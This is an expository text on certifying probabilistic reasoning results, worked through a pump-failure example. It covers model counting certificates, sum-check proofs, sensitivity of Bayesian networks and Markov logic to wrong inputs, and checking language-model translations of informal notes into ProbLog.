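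Bryant proves that rounding itself causes little error in circuits like D4's if no weight is negative. With up to ten million basic statements, at least eight digits of the result are correct, provided that the number format has a wide enough range. The competition required much less accuracy. In 2020 its organisers accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, so 0.21 or 0.24 would have passed for the pump. They later tightened the limit to 0.1%.

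Negative weights, such as those that lifted methods use to remove the quantifier "some", are more dangerous because large numbers may cancel and leave mostly rounding error. With negative weights, Bryant's program calculates an interval that must contain the true value. If the interval is too wide even at high precision, the program switches to exact fractions.

### Approximate counts

Approximate counters can handle some formulas that are too hard for exact counters. A well-known method adds random conditions to the formula, each requiring an even (or odd) number of the statements in a random selection to be true. Each condition removes about half of the satisfying worlds. If a formula has a million satisfying worlds, about 61 are left after 14 conditions. If a solver finds 61, multiplying by 2¹⁴ gives an estimate of 999,424. The program repeats this with new random conditions and takes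 the median of the estimates.

The user chooses two numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate should lie between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1 and a true count of 224, the range runs from about 204 to 246.

ApproxMCCert, a tool Fichte and Szeider list as related work, certifies counts of this kind. A formal proof, done once in the proof assistant Isabelle, shows that the method has the promised accuracy. For each run, the solver must also supply certificates for its answers, including proofs that it has listed all the remaining worlds.

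The error probability δ covers only the random choice of conditions. For any fixed formula, the checker accepts an estimate outside the range with probability at most δ. The guarantee doesn't cover a wrong formula or a wrong premise, and δ = 0.01 doesn't mean that a claim about the pump has a 99% chance of being true.

The checker has to draw the random conditions itself, after the producer has committed to the formula. If the producer could choose them, and one run in a hundred gave a bad estimate, it could try 100 sets of conditions and have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad estimate to submit. The certificates for the solver's answers would all still be valid.

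### Asking random questions

A checker that can ask the producer questions may not need a long certificate. Minea's (2019) lecture slides on interactive proofs describe a verifier that has limited time, can make random choices, and exchanges messages with an untrustworthy prover. Some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover can convince it of a false one with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange makes the error probability as small as desired. Minea's example is a claim about how many worlds satisfy a formula.

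The best-known method for sums of this kind is the sum-check protocol. For the pump, let *c*, *w* and *m* stand for the power cut, the worn seal and the missed alarm, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression *c* + (1 − *c*)*wm* equals 1 in the five worlds where the pump stops and 0 in the other three. The weight of a world is

(0.8 − 0.6*c*)(0.9 − 0.8*w*)(0.7 − 0.4*m*),

because the first factor is 0.2 if there is a power cut and 0.8 if not, and the others work in the same way. The prover claims that the product of the two expressions, added up over the eight worlds, is 0.224.

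In the first round, the prover sums over the seal and the alarm but leaves *c* as a variable, and sends the verifier the result, (0.8 − 0.6*c*)(0.03 + 0.97*c*). The verifier sets *c* to 0 and gets 0.024, the probability that the pump stops without a power cut, then sets *c* to 1 and gets 0.2. These add up to the claimed 0.224, but the prover could have made up an expression that gives this total. The verifier therefore picks a random value for *c*, such as 3. The expression then equals −2.94, and the prover has to justify that number in the same way, even though *c* = 3 doesn't describe any possible world.

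| Round | Prover's message | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Required sum | Random value | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8 − 0.6*c*)(0.03 + 0.97*c*) | 0.024 | 0.2 | 0.224 | *c* = 3 | −2.94 |
| 2 | −(0.9 − 0.8*w*)(3 − 0.6*w*) | −2.7 | −0.24 | −2.94 | *w* = 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.7(0.7 − 0.4*m*)(3 − 4*m*) | 1.47 | −0.21 | 1.26 | *m* = 5 | 15.47 |

After the third round, the verifier puts 3, 2 and 5 into the original product itself. It gets 15.47, so it accepts.

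Suppose the prover had claimed 0.3. The expression in its first message would have to sum to 0.3, so it would differ from the correct one. Two different quadratic expressions agree at no more than two values, so a random choice will almost certainly leave the prover with another false number to justify. This continues until the verifier's own calculation exposes the error. Real versions use whole numbers modulo a large prime *p* to avoid rounding. With the pump's three rounds, the verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most 6/*p*.

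For the 100 pumps, the verifier would need only 201 short rounds and one calculation of its own. The method doesn't reduce the prover's work, because the prover's first message already requires a sum over nearly all the basic statements. If nobody can count the worlds, the method can't be used.

Even when counting is possible, the prover may have to use a slower method than a practical solver would. To avoid this slowdown, *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) presents the first interactive protocol for the Davis–Putnam procedure, an early method for solving satisfiability problems. The protocol covers only formulas that no world satisfies, so the count is zero.

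A record of the conversation doesn't convince anyone who wasn't there, because they can't tell whether the prover knew the verifier's choices in advance. A prover who knew that the verifier would pick *c* = 3 could claim a sum of 0.3, send an expression with that sum and the correct value, −2.94, at 3, and answer the remaining rounds honestly. A common remedy is to compute the "random" values from the earlier messages with a cryptographic hash function. This turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later, but readers have to trust the hash function too.

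### Systems that change over time

The pump example has so far covered only one month. Over an unlimited number of months, the list of possible worlds is infinite, so a certificate needs another form. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) relates weighted model counting to probabilistic model checking, the usual way of analysing such systems.

Suppose that each month a running pump stops with probability 0.05, its owner retires it with probability 0.15, and otherwise it keeps running. A certificate can assign each state a nonnegative number, with 1 for "stopped". The number for any other state must be at least the probability-weighted average of the numbers for the next month's possible states. This assignment, called a supermartingale, proves that the probability of ever stopping is at most the number for the starting state.

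If the certificate assigns 0 to "retired" and 0.25 to "running", next month's average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the certificate is valid. If it assigned 0.2 to "running", the average would be 0.21, which is more than 0.2, so a checker would reject the certificate. If an operator chooses each month how hard to run the pump, the system is a Markov decision process. The condition then has to hold for every choice, and the bound applies even to the worst strategy.

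A certificate for a lower bound needs more than the reversed inequality. If a pump were certain to stay in the state "running" forever, any number assigned to that state would equal next month's average. The producer could then choose 1 and "prove" that the pump is certain to stop. The certificate must also rule out such endless loops, for example by showing that the pump will eventually stop or retire.

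### From the program to the number

CPOG and count-catcher both start from a formula in clauses, so neither certifies a whole ProbLog or Markov logic query from the source text to the final probability, though another tool might. For a ProbLog program, other software must first replace variables with individuals, remove circular rules, turn "if" into "if and only if", and attach the weights.

A mistake in that translation could make the result wrong even though every check of the circuit succeeds. Suppose the translator keeps "if" where it should write "if and only if". The formula then requires the pump to stop when there is a power cut, or when the seal is worn and the staff miss the alarm, but it also allows the pump to stop without either cause. "Stops" can therefore be true with all eight selections of facts, and the certified probability would be 1 instead of 0.224.

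An encoding lemma, proved once for the whole translator, could close this gap. It would have to show that the satisfying worlds of the translator's output correspond to the selections of facts from which the program derives the query, and that each world has the same weight as its corresponding selection. A conditional probability would also need two certificates, one for each of its counts.

Markov logic also makes exact arithmetic difficult. A rule weight of 2.197 multiplies a world's score by *e*^2.197, which is irrational and so cannot be written as a fraction. A certificate would have to use an interval that contains this factor and carry the interval through two weighted counts, one for the query and one for *Z*.

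Lifted inference is harder to certify this way, because CPOG needs the formula with all individuals filled in. To keep the advantage of lifting, a certificate would have to prove that the program can validly treat the individuals as interchangeable.

Fichte and Szeider's count of Latin squares shows how Lean could check such an argument. They grouped the squares by second row and proved in Lean that certain second rows allow the same number of squares. They then had to count the squares for only seven types of second row. Lean checked the certificates for those counts and the symmetry argument that combines them.

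## How far the answer moves when the numbers are wrong

A certificate can prove that 0.224 follows from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, but those three inputs are estimates. Anyone who relies on the answer also needs to know how much it would change if one of them were wrong.

The pump stops with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *wm*), where *c*, *w* and *m* now stand for the probabilities of a power cut, a worn seal and a missed alarm. Raising *c* by 0.01 adds 0.0097 to the answer, raising *w* by 0.01 adds 0.0024, and raising *m* by 0.01 adds 0.0008. An error in the figure for power cuts therefore moves the answer about twelve times as far as an equal error in the figure for the alarm. Larger models rarely have a formula short enough to read, but there is a general limit on how far the answer can move in any Bayesian network.

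### One wrong number

The limit concerns odds. A statement with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1/4. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, prove that if one probability in the network changes, then

|ln O′(answer) − ln O(answer)| ≤ |ln O′(input) − ln O(input)|,

where O stands for the odds before the change and O′ for the odds after it. In other words, the odds of the answer change by at most the same factor as the odds of the input. This also holds for answers that depend on evidence.

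Suppose the staff miss the alarm with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The odds of a missed alarm rise from 3/7 to 3/2, a factor of 3.5. The odds that the pump stops can then rise or fall by a factor of at most 3.5, so the new probability that it stops is between 0.076 and 0.503. The actual value is 0.248, which raises the odds by only 14%.

The limit follows from the weights of possible worlds. The change doubles the weight of every world in which the staff miss the alarm and multiplies the weight of every other world by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. The odds of a claim are the total weight of the worlds where it is true divided by the total weight of the worlds where it is false. The first total can at most double and the second can shrink to no less than 4/7 of its size, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most 2 ÷ (4/7) = 3.5. If several numbers are wrong, we can change them one at a time and multiply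 the factors.

The argument doesn't depend on the rules, so a checker that has the answer can apply the limit without further counting. But the limit has to allow for the most sensitive network that could contain the number.

Some networks reach this limit. In one of Chan and Darwiche's examples, there is a report of people leaving a building, but nobody has seen smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that somebody tampered with the fire alarm. Raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises the answer to 0.65. An error of 0.016 in that input therefore moves the answer by 0.15, even though the odds of both change by the same factor.

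Their worst case combines an input probability close to 0 or 1 with an answer close to neither. For example, suppose one pump in 1,000 has a cracked casing, and a gauge for detecting cracks is wrong once in 1,000 readings. If the gauge reports a crack, the probability that the pump has one is 0.5, because correct and false reports of cracks are equally common. If only one pump in 10,000 has a crack, the probability falls to 0.09, and if no pumps do, it falls to 0. Few people could say from experience whether one pump in 1,000 or one in 10,000 has a crack.

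The table uses the limit to show how far one input can be off before the answer might move by more than 0.05.

| Answer | Safe range for an input of 0.5 | Safe range for an input of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.0064 to 0.0157 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0082 to 0.0122 |

Answers near 0 or 1 are safer in this sense, but an absolute change of 0.05 is the wrong measure for rare accidents. If the probability of an explosion is 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the answer has moved by less than 0.001, but the risk is ten times as high.

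### Diagnosis with noisy numbers

Chan and Darwiche studied the question because their software kept finding influential numbers, but earlier experiments had suggested that networks tolerate large errors. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues ran those experiments on networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease, and reported them in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996). Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues describe the set-up and try to explain the result in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013).

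The three networks had 42, 146 and 245 variables and contained three kinds of number. A link probability is the chance that a disease causes a certain finding, a leak probability is the chance that the finding appears without any of the listed causes, and a prior is the frequency of a disease. The researchers added random noise to one kind at a time, at three levels. Even at the lowest level, a typical error could turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.29 or 0.98. They made ten noisy copies for each combination of network, kind of number and noise level. Including the three originals, they had 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times in total.

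The measure was the average probability that a network gave to the correct diagnosis. Noise in the network's probabilities lowered this average, but only modestly considering the size of the errors. Errors in the link probabilities did the most harm and mainly made the networks miss diseases that were present. The average also fell only modestly when patients had diseases that the network didn't include.

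One explanation, which agrees with Chan and Darwiche's analysis, is that answers very close to 1 are hard to move. Once all the test results were in, the original networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.978.

The other explanation concerns the score. Suppose 70% of a group of patients have a disease. System A gives every patient a probability of 0.7. System B gives half of them, chosen at random, a probability of 1 and the rest 0.4. Both systems give the truth an average probability of 0.58, so they get the same score. (Henrion and colleagues give 0.56 because of an addition error.) But three in ten of the patients to whom system B gives a probability of 1 are healthy. A certificate comes with a single claim, so its reader receives one of B's answers and doesn't benefit from the average.

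Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also question the noise, arguing that comparisons between kinds of number may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. Henrion and colleagues report that at all three levels most of the noisy values clustered near 0 and 1 instead. The finding that links matter most may therefore not hold for errors of a realistic size.

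### One number used a thousand times

In the liver networks, each number had its own random error, so opposite errors could partly cancel. A general rule applies the same number to every individual, so an error in that number shifts the answer in the same direction each time.

Markov logic shows how much this can matter. Let Q be "the storeroom is damp" and R(x) "seal x is worn", and let the only formula be "Q and R(x)", with rule weight *w*, for *n* seals. If Q is false, the formula is false for every seal, and the 2ⁿ possible worlds each score 1. If Q is true, each seal contributes a factor of *e*^*w* if worn and 1 if sound, so the scores add up to (1 + *e*^*w*)ⁿ. Therefore

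P(Q) = 1 / (1 + (2 / (1 + *e*^*w*))ⁿ).

| Number of seals | P(Q) with *w* = 0.01 | P(Q) with *w* = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.488 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.378 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The two weights give almost the same probability that a seal in a damp storeroom is worn, 0.5025 and 0.4975, and it would take data on tens of thousands of seals to tell them apart. Yet with 1,000 seals, one weight makes the storeroom almost certainly damp and the other makes it almost certainly dry, before anyone has inspected a seal.

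A ProbLog program could contain the same conditional probabilities for the seals. The storeroom's own probability would then stay at the value the programmer gave it, because uninspected seals are not evidence.

The possible-worlds argument still gives a limit for Markov logic. Changing the weight by 0.02 can multiply a world's score by up to *e*^0.02 for each seal, so with 1,000 seals the log-odds can move by up to 20, though in this example they move by 10. Because the limit grows with the number of individuals, it soon stops being useful.

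Koponen (2025), in *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks*, proves that such behaviour is common. Suppose a model has only one formula, which meets some mild conditions. Even if the formula's weight is only slightly above 0, there is a set of worlds whose probability approaches 1 as the domain grows, whereas it would approach 0 if the weight were 0.

Increasing the weight and increasing the domain can also have opposite effects. With the rule that nobody is linked to two others, a high enough weight makes it almost certain that there are no exceptions among a fixed number of people, but at any fixed weight, adding enough people makes at least one exception almost certain.

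*Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) studies models of points that may be coloured and may have arrows between them. Its formulas describe pairs of points, and the table shows three choices of weights from one of its examples. The number ε can be arbitrarily small.

| Weight if both are coloured | Weight if neither is | Weight if only one is | Very large domains |
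|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 2ε | 1.5ε | All points are coloured or none are, each with probability 1/2 |
| 2ε | ε | 1.5ε | All points are coloured |
| 2ε | ε | 2ε | Nearly all points are coloured, and the probabilities of some statements never settle |

This is because *n* points form *n*² pairs. With 100 points and an ε of 0.01, lowering the weight for uncoloured pairs from 2ε to ε divides the score of a world without coloured points by *e*^100.

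Tousinejad and Koponen also give a quick procedure for determining the large-domain behaviour of this family of models from the weights. The first and third rows require exact coincidences between weights, which almost never occur when the weights are learned from data. But if a model's weights nearly meet the first row's condition, a small correction to them can still switch the model from "all coloured" to "none coloured".

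### Making the answer independent of the domain size

A model is projective if adding individuals never changes the probabilities of statements about those already in it. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, give the example of a Facebook group with 100 members. If Facebook gains 1,000 users outside the group, our predictions about the group should not change. In a projective model, buying more pumps also can't make an error in a general rule more serious for a pump the company already has.

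Jaeger and Schulte identify properties that a checker could test by reading the rules. A ProbLog program is projective if, in every rule, each variable in the conditions also occurs in the conclusion. The rule "stops(X) :- seal_worn(X), alarm_missed(X)" passes this test. The rule "alert :- seal_worn(X)" fails because X does not occur in its conclusion. The alert sounds if any seal is worn, so each new seal makes an alert more likely.

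A Markov logic model is projective if all the statements within a formula have the same variables. This condition excludes the formula "Q and R(x)" and the rule that friends of smokers smoke. Under it, a person's smoking would have to be independent of their friendships, and Jaeger and Schulte leave open whether many useful models meet the condition. Some probabilities should also depend on the domain size, such as the probability that at least one pump in a factory will stop.

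Another remedy is to divide the rule weights by a number that grows with the domain. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021) describes one way to do this: count the instances of a formula in which each statement can occur, and divide the formula's weight by the largest count. In the storeroom example, Q occurs in all *n* instances, so the weight becomes *w*/*n*. As *n* grows, the odds of Q now approach *e*^(*w*/2). With *w* = 0.01, the probability that the storeroom is damp is 0.501, whether it holds ten seals or a million.

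But the probability that a particular seal is worn in a damp storeroom now approaches 0.5 for every *w*. Scaling gives the weight a lasting effect on Q, instead of letting it drive Q towards 0 or 1, but removes its lasting effect on the individual seals. Weitkämper proves that scaling has the same defect for the formula "if P, then R(x)".

For the points and arrows, Tousinejad and Koponen prove that if all the weights are scaled by dividing them by *n*, the probability of every statement of first-order logic approaches 0 or 1 as *n* grows, and the weights don't affect which. In very large domains, small errors in the weights therefore have almost no effect, but neither does the information the weights were meant to express. Koponen knows of no scaling that preserves the influence of the weights in general, and asks what would make one scaling "right" and another wrong.

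Weitkämper prefers to scale weights in relational logistic regression, a directed relative of Markov logic. There the scaled weights do determine the probabilities in large domains, and an algorithm can compute them. A scaled weight measures the effect of a *proportion* of individuals, so it suits a model trained on a random sample of a larger population, but not an alert that a single worn seal can set off. Mutual influence can also be hard to represent in a directed model. In Koponen's example, each person's risk of flu depends on how many others have it, and the others' risk depends on that person too.

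### Checking robustness can be as hard as finding the answer

A producer might want to certify that the answer will move by less than δ as long as each input stays within a given distance of its stated value. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for systems in which a Markov logic model or a Bayesian network combines probabilities supplied by neural networks. An attacker can change an image slightly, which changes the neural networks' outputs and can therefore move the final answer.

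Yang and colleagues prove that working out how far the answer can move when the model's weights change slightly is at least as hard as estimating the answer itself. Suppose a program could always work this out. To find the unknown probability of a claim, we add a weight β that multiplies the score of every world where the claim is true by *e*^β, which multiplies the claim's odds by the same factor. We then use the program to measure how far the probability moves when β changes slightly.

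The probability moves most when it is 1/2, which is when *e*^β cancels the original odds. For the claim that the pump stops, the largest movement is at β = 1.243, so the original odds are *e*^−1.243, or 0.289, and the original probability is 0.224. The number of questions we must ask the program grows only with the square of the precision we want. Deciding robustness is therefore #P-hard for Markov logic in general.

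The result applies to a program that always gives the right verdict. A checker can still use Chan and Darwiche's limit to confirm robustness quickly in many cases. A producer who can compute the answer can often also compute an interval for it.

Suppose the probability is 0.1 to 0.3 for a power cut, 0.05 to 0.15 for a worn seal, and 0.2 to 0.4 for a missed alarm. Every fault makes a stop more likely, so the probability of a stop ranges from 0.109, with all three inputs at their lowest, to 0.342, with all three at their highest. An ordinary certificate can prove each endpoint. If the rules contain "not", raising an input may lower the answer, and a full check may have to cover 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints for *n* inputs.

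For Markov logic, the answer is one sum of scores divided by another. Yang and colleagues bound the two sums separately, assuming that a program can compute each of them exactly. This could give the same input a different value in each sum, which would make the interval too wide, so they add a penalty for such differences. Every choice of penalty gives a valid interval, so the producer can search for one that gives a narrow interval. For Bayesian networks in the shape of a binary tree, they find the exact interval by working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

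We still assumed that the faults are independent when we calculated these intervals. For the earlier interval of [0.2, 0.3], we dropped that assumption but treated the three figures as exact. If we drop both assumptions, the interval becomes [0.1, 0.45].

### Which number to measure next

Calculations about systems that change over time also use the same number repeatedly. In the last section's example, a pump that stops with probability 0.05 each month has a 0.25 probability of stopping before its owner retires it. If the monthly figure is 0.06 instead, the answer rises to 0.286, an increase more than three times the error.

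Such systems are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate how sensitive an answer is to each input, even when the inputs are intervals. In one example, a vehicle has to deliver a package across five types of terrain. It sometimes slips and fails to move, and the researchers estimate how often from a limited number of trials on each terrain. These estimates give an expected journey of 25.51 steps, while the true figure is 21.62.

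| Terrain | Trials so far | Estimated probability of slipping | Sensitivity of the estimate | Effect of one more trial on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 steps |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

A sensitivity of 16 means that an error of 0.01 changes the expected journey by about 0.16 steps. The estimate is most sensitive to terrain 4, but that terrain has already had 60 trials, so another trial on terrain 1 would narrow the result far more. Terrain 3 has no effect because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

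When the inputs are exact numbers, computing each sensitivity requires solving one additional system of linear equations. When the inputs are intervals, Badings and colleagues differentiate the solution of a linear program. If a user wants only the few most influential inputs, solving another linear program identifies them without computing every sensitivity, which is usually orders of magnitude faster. The methods work on models with more than a million states and thousands of inputs.

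However, these models list every state, and only 20 true-or-false statements produce about a million states. The sensitivities describe the effects of small errors only, so a producer who suspects large errors should also calculate an interval.

### What to attach to a certificate

A sensitivity statement should give a range for each input and the evidence behind it, such as the number of months in the electricity company's records. It should then show what happens to the answer when each input varies alone and when all of them vary together. For the pump, with the ranges used above, it could look like this:

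| Input | Stated value | Range | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.127 to 0.321 |
| Seal worn | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.212 to 0.236 |
| Alarm missed | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.216 to 0.232 |
| All three | | | 0.109 to 0.342 |

The certificate should list the input values that produce each endpoint, so that a checker can confirm the calculation. It should also record whether the calculation assumes that the inputs remain independent. Without that assumption, the range in the last row would be 0.1 to 0.45.

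The statement should also report how wrong an input would have to be to change a decision. Suppose again that a repair is worth its price if the pump stops with probability above 0.15. If the other two figures are correct, the decision changes only if the probability of a power cut is below about 0.124. An error in just the seal figure or just the alarm figure could not change the decision, because power cuts alone stop the pump with probability 0.2. The owner should therefore ask the electricity company for better data before paying for a study of worn seals.

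Chan and Darwiche's software draws up such lists automatically. In the fire-alarm example, if there is smoke but no report of people leaving, the probability of a fire is 0.25. The software finds five single changes that would raise it to 0.5. One raises the initial probability of a fire from 0.01 to 0.03, and another raises the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.80. A reader can dismiss an 80% chance of tampering at once, but may want to know where the 0.01 for fires came from.

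If a model has general rules, the statement should include the domain size and the answer for other plausible sizes, unless the model is projective. For Markov logic, it should also include the answer at the highest and lowest plausible values of each rule weight. In the storeroom model with 1,000 seals, for example, the probability could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.993 if the weight is known only to lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

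## Turning ordinary claims into formal ones

A sensitivity statement accounts for possible errors in a program's numbers, but someone has to write the program first. Suppose an engineer writes: "The pump stops when the power fails. It also stops when the seal is worn and nobody hears the alarm. We lose power about one month in five. The alarm goes unheard three times in ten. Seals seldom wear out." A language model can turn these notes into the five-line ProbLog program from earlier. A checker takes only that program as input, not the notes, so it doesn't check the translation.

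### Three ways to get the pump wrong

The model can write a wrong rule, leave out a cause or a dependence, or invent a number.

| Error | Kind | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule says that a worn seal stops the pump, with no condition about the alarm | Wrong rule | 0.28 | 0.224 |
| No rule for the motor, which burns out in 5% of months | Omitted cause | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| No line for the staff shortages that make worn seals and missed alarms more likely | Omitted dependence | 0.224 | 0.24 |
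| "Seldom" becomes 0.01, but the true figure is 0.1 | Invented number | 0.202 | 0.224 |

A checker would accept all four calculations. Anyone who compares the program with the notes can find the wrong rule. The notes don't mention the motor or the staff shortages, so even a perfect translation would omit them. Only someone who knows the pump could notice that they are missing.

The invented number is easy to miss because "0.01::seal_worn" looks just like "0.2::power_cut", although the notes support only the 0.2. A producer could label each line with the sentence or record it came from, and mark any line that has no source.

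### Where the numbers come from

Some problems state every probability in the text. According to *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026), Nafar and colleagues got better results on probabilistic reasoning with probabilistic logic programs than with language models alone, but they assumed the probabilities were given.

Leaving the calculation to a program avoids the errors a language model can make when it calculates. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave six language models tables of frequencies and asked for the most common outcome. As the number of outcomes rose from 12 to 54, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 59% to 21%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 96% or above. Changing the labels but not the frequencies could also change a model's score. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not hold for newer ones. ProbLog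 doesn't make such mistakes, whichever model writes the program, but it can't correct a claim that the model has translated wrongly.

OrLog is a search system that derives a logical formula from the query and uses a language model to get the numbers for it. For the query "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums", one model splits the query into four basic statements and a formula that joins them. For each candidate, OrLog then prompts a model to judge whether each statement is true. It compares the model's scores for "True" and "False" as the next word and converts them into a number between 0 and 1. ProbLog combines the four numbers using the formula, and OrLog ranks the candidates by the result.

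Suppose a candidate has a 0.95 probability of being a museum, 0.9 of being in Paris, 0.05 of being in Amsterdam and 0.2 of being an art museum. ProbLog returns 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95) × 0.8, or about 0.69. This calculation treats the two locations as independent. If no museum is in both cities, the location probabilities should be added, which gives about 0.72.

Hoveyda and colleagues tested OrLog on 1,727 queries and compared it with language models that judged each candidate directly. When the models also received a description of each candidate, OrLog's top results were more often correct, especially for queries containing "or", and it used about 90% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The researchers couldn't measure how often the formulas were wrong because they had no reference translations, but they inspected a sample and found the quality satisfactory.

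They also point out that the models' numbers are degrees of support, not strictly probabilities. A search engine can work well with such numbers if they rank the candidates correctly. For the pump, the size of the number matters too, because the owner compares it with the cost of a repair.

### When the model also supplies the structure

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo et al., 2026) studies questions with two competing answers, where a language model has to supply both the relevant factors and the probabilities. It builds on an earlier system called BIRD, in which a model lists factors that could matter in a general situation and the values each could take. For each combination of values, BIRD multiplies its probability by the probability of the answer given that combination, then adds up the products. The pump's table of eight worlds has the same form. But the list of factors is often short, and BIRD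 returns "unknown" if the details of a case match none of them.

ANCHOR produces a longer list of factors. The model writes many sentences for and against each answer, extracts factors from them and groups the factors by theme. For a particular case, it retrieves the factors that seem relevant and has the model vote several times on which to keep. The model then estimates the probability of the first answer given each factor alone.

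A method called naive Bayes combines these estimates by multiplying their odds. Suppose the model estimates a 0.8 probability that the seal is worn from each of two findings: the seal is five years old, and nobody has replaced it in five years. Each estimate has odds of 4 to 1, so together they give 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. But the two findings are nearly the same fact, so naive Bayes has counted it twice.

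To reduce this double counting, ANCHOR also has the model group related factors under a hidden cause in a Bayesian network. Here the hidden cause could be "the seal is old", with probability 0.8 if the seal is worn and 0.2 if it is not. The network then gives 0.76, and ANCHOR reports a weighted average of the two results.

Qiu and colleagues found that ANCHOR returns "unknown" much less often than earlier systems and gives more reliable probabilities than asking a model directly. One of their measures was agreement with people's preferences in pairwise comparisons, and those preferences can differ from how often events happen.

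The method can fail badly when factors matter only in combination. Suppose we know that the seal is worn and that the staff will miss the alarm, which together make the pump certain to stop. The probability of a stop is 0.44 given only the worn seal and 0.28 given only the missed alarm. Because both are below one half, ANCHOR's naive Bayes formula treats each as evidence that the pump will keep running, and gives a 0.23 probability of a stop. Part of the error comes from starting with even odds between the two answers, but even with the correct starting odds and exact conditional probabilities, naive Bayes would give only 0.51. A certificate of this kind could contain only correct numbers as inputs and still give a badly wrong answer, because naive Bayes can't represent the rule that the two factors together stop the pump.

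### Trees of smaller claims

*Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) presents a system that divides a claim into smaller claims until it can't usefully divide them further. For each small claim, the system retrieves evidence from documents, images or video. A language model first scores the claim based on a general description of the situation, then adjusts the score as it reads each piece of evidence. The resulting tree shows a reader which part of the original claim has weak support.

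Combining the scores does not require assuming independence, because the probability of "A and B" is always the probability of B times the probability of A given B. If a worn seal drowns out the alarm, the model should assign "alarm missed" a probability of 1 given that the seal is worn. The probability of both is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Sanders and Van Durme found that this rule penalises answers that divide into more parts, so they compare answers by averaging the scores instead. An average can help choose between answers, but it is not the probability that all the parts are true. For "the seal is worn and the staff miss the alarm", the average of 0.1 and 0.3 is 0.2, but the probability that both parts are true can't be more than 0.1.

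With averaging, Bonsai answered 87.7% of questions correctly on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, and 65.5% on TVQA, which asks about television clips. The best earlier methods with readable reasoning reached 79.2% and 49.4%. When GPT-4o chose the final answer after reading the small claims and their scores, accuracy rose to 95.6% and 68.8%. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that this makes the method less transparent. A reader can still inspect the tree, but no stated rule determines the answer from it.

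### Checking a translation

A checker for translations needs something to compare the formula with. One option is to ask another language model whether the formula matches the sentence, but that model can make mistakes as well. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a grammar of English that linguists built by hand. Their system takes four steps:

1. The grammar lists the possible structures of the sentence.
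2. Another program works out the possible scopes of words such as "every" and "some". "Every student saw a teacher", for example, can mean that they all saw the same teacher or that each saw some teacher.
3. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula of first-order logic.
4. A solver tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to one of these readings.

The system certifies the translation if it finds an equivalent reading. It rejects the translation only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none is equivalent. It abstains if the search is incomplete or the solver can't decide. The certificate records the sentence, the chosen reading, the rules used and the result of the comparison, so another program can repeat the check.

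Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 1,000 correct translations of long sentences and 1,000 with a single error, such as a reversed implication or a missing condition. It classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language model acting as a judge accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. The judges were small models from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current model would do.

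FOL-Proof's results depend on conversion rules that Clark and Katz wrote for each benchmark, with help from a language model. The benchmarks also use a limited kind of English. On the ProofWriter benchmark, the system abstained on 22% of the correct translations. When Clark and Katz required a certificate for every premise and every question, all the system's answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions. When it used the first translation that ran, without certificates, it answered 76.5% of all the questions correctly, and 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct.

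A certified translation can also have a meaning the writer did not intend. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". The grammar allows this reading, but English speakers hardly ever mean it. The pump's rule, written as one English sentence, can also be read as requiring a missed alarm in every case. If the grammar allows that reading, the system could certify a program that returns 0.084 instead of 0.224. A certificate should therefore show the chosen reading in plain words, so that the engineer can reject a wrong reading.

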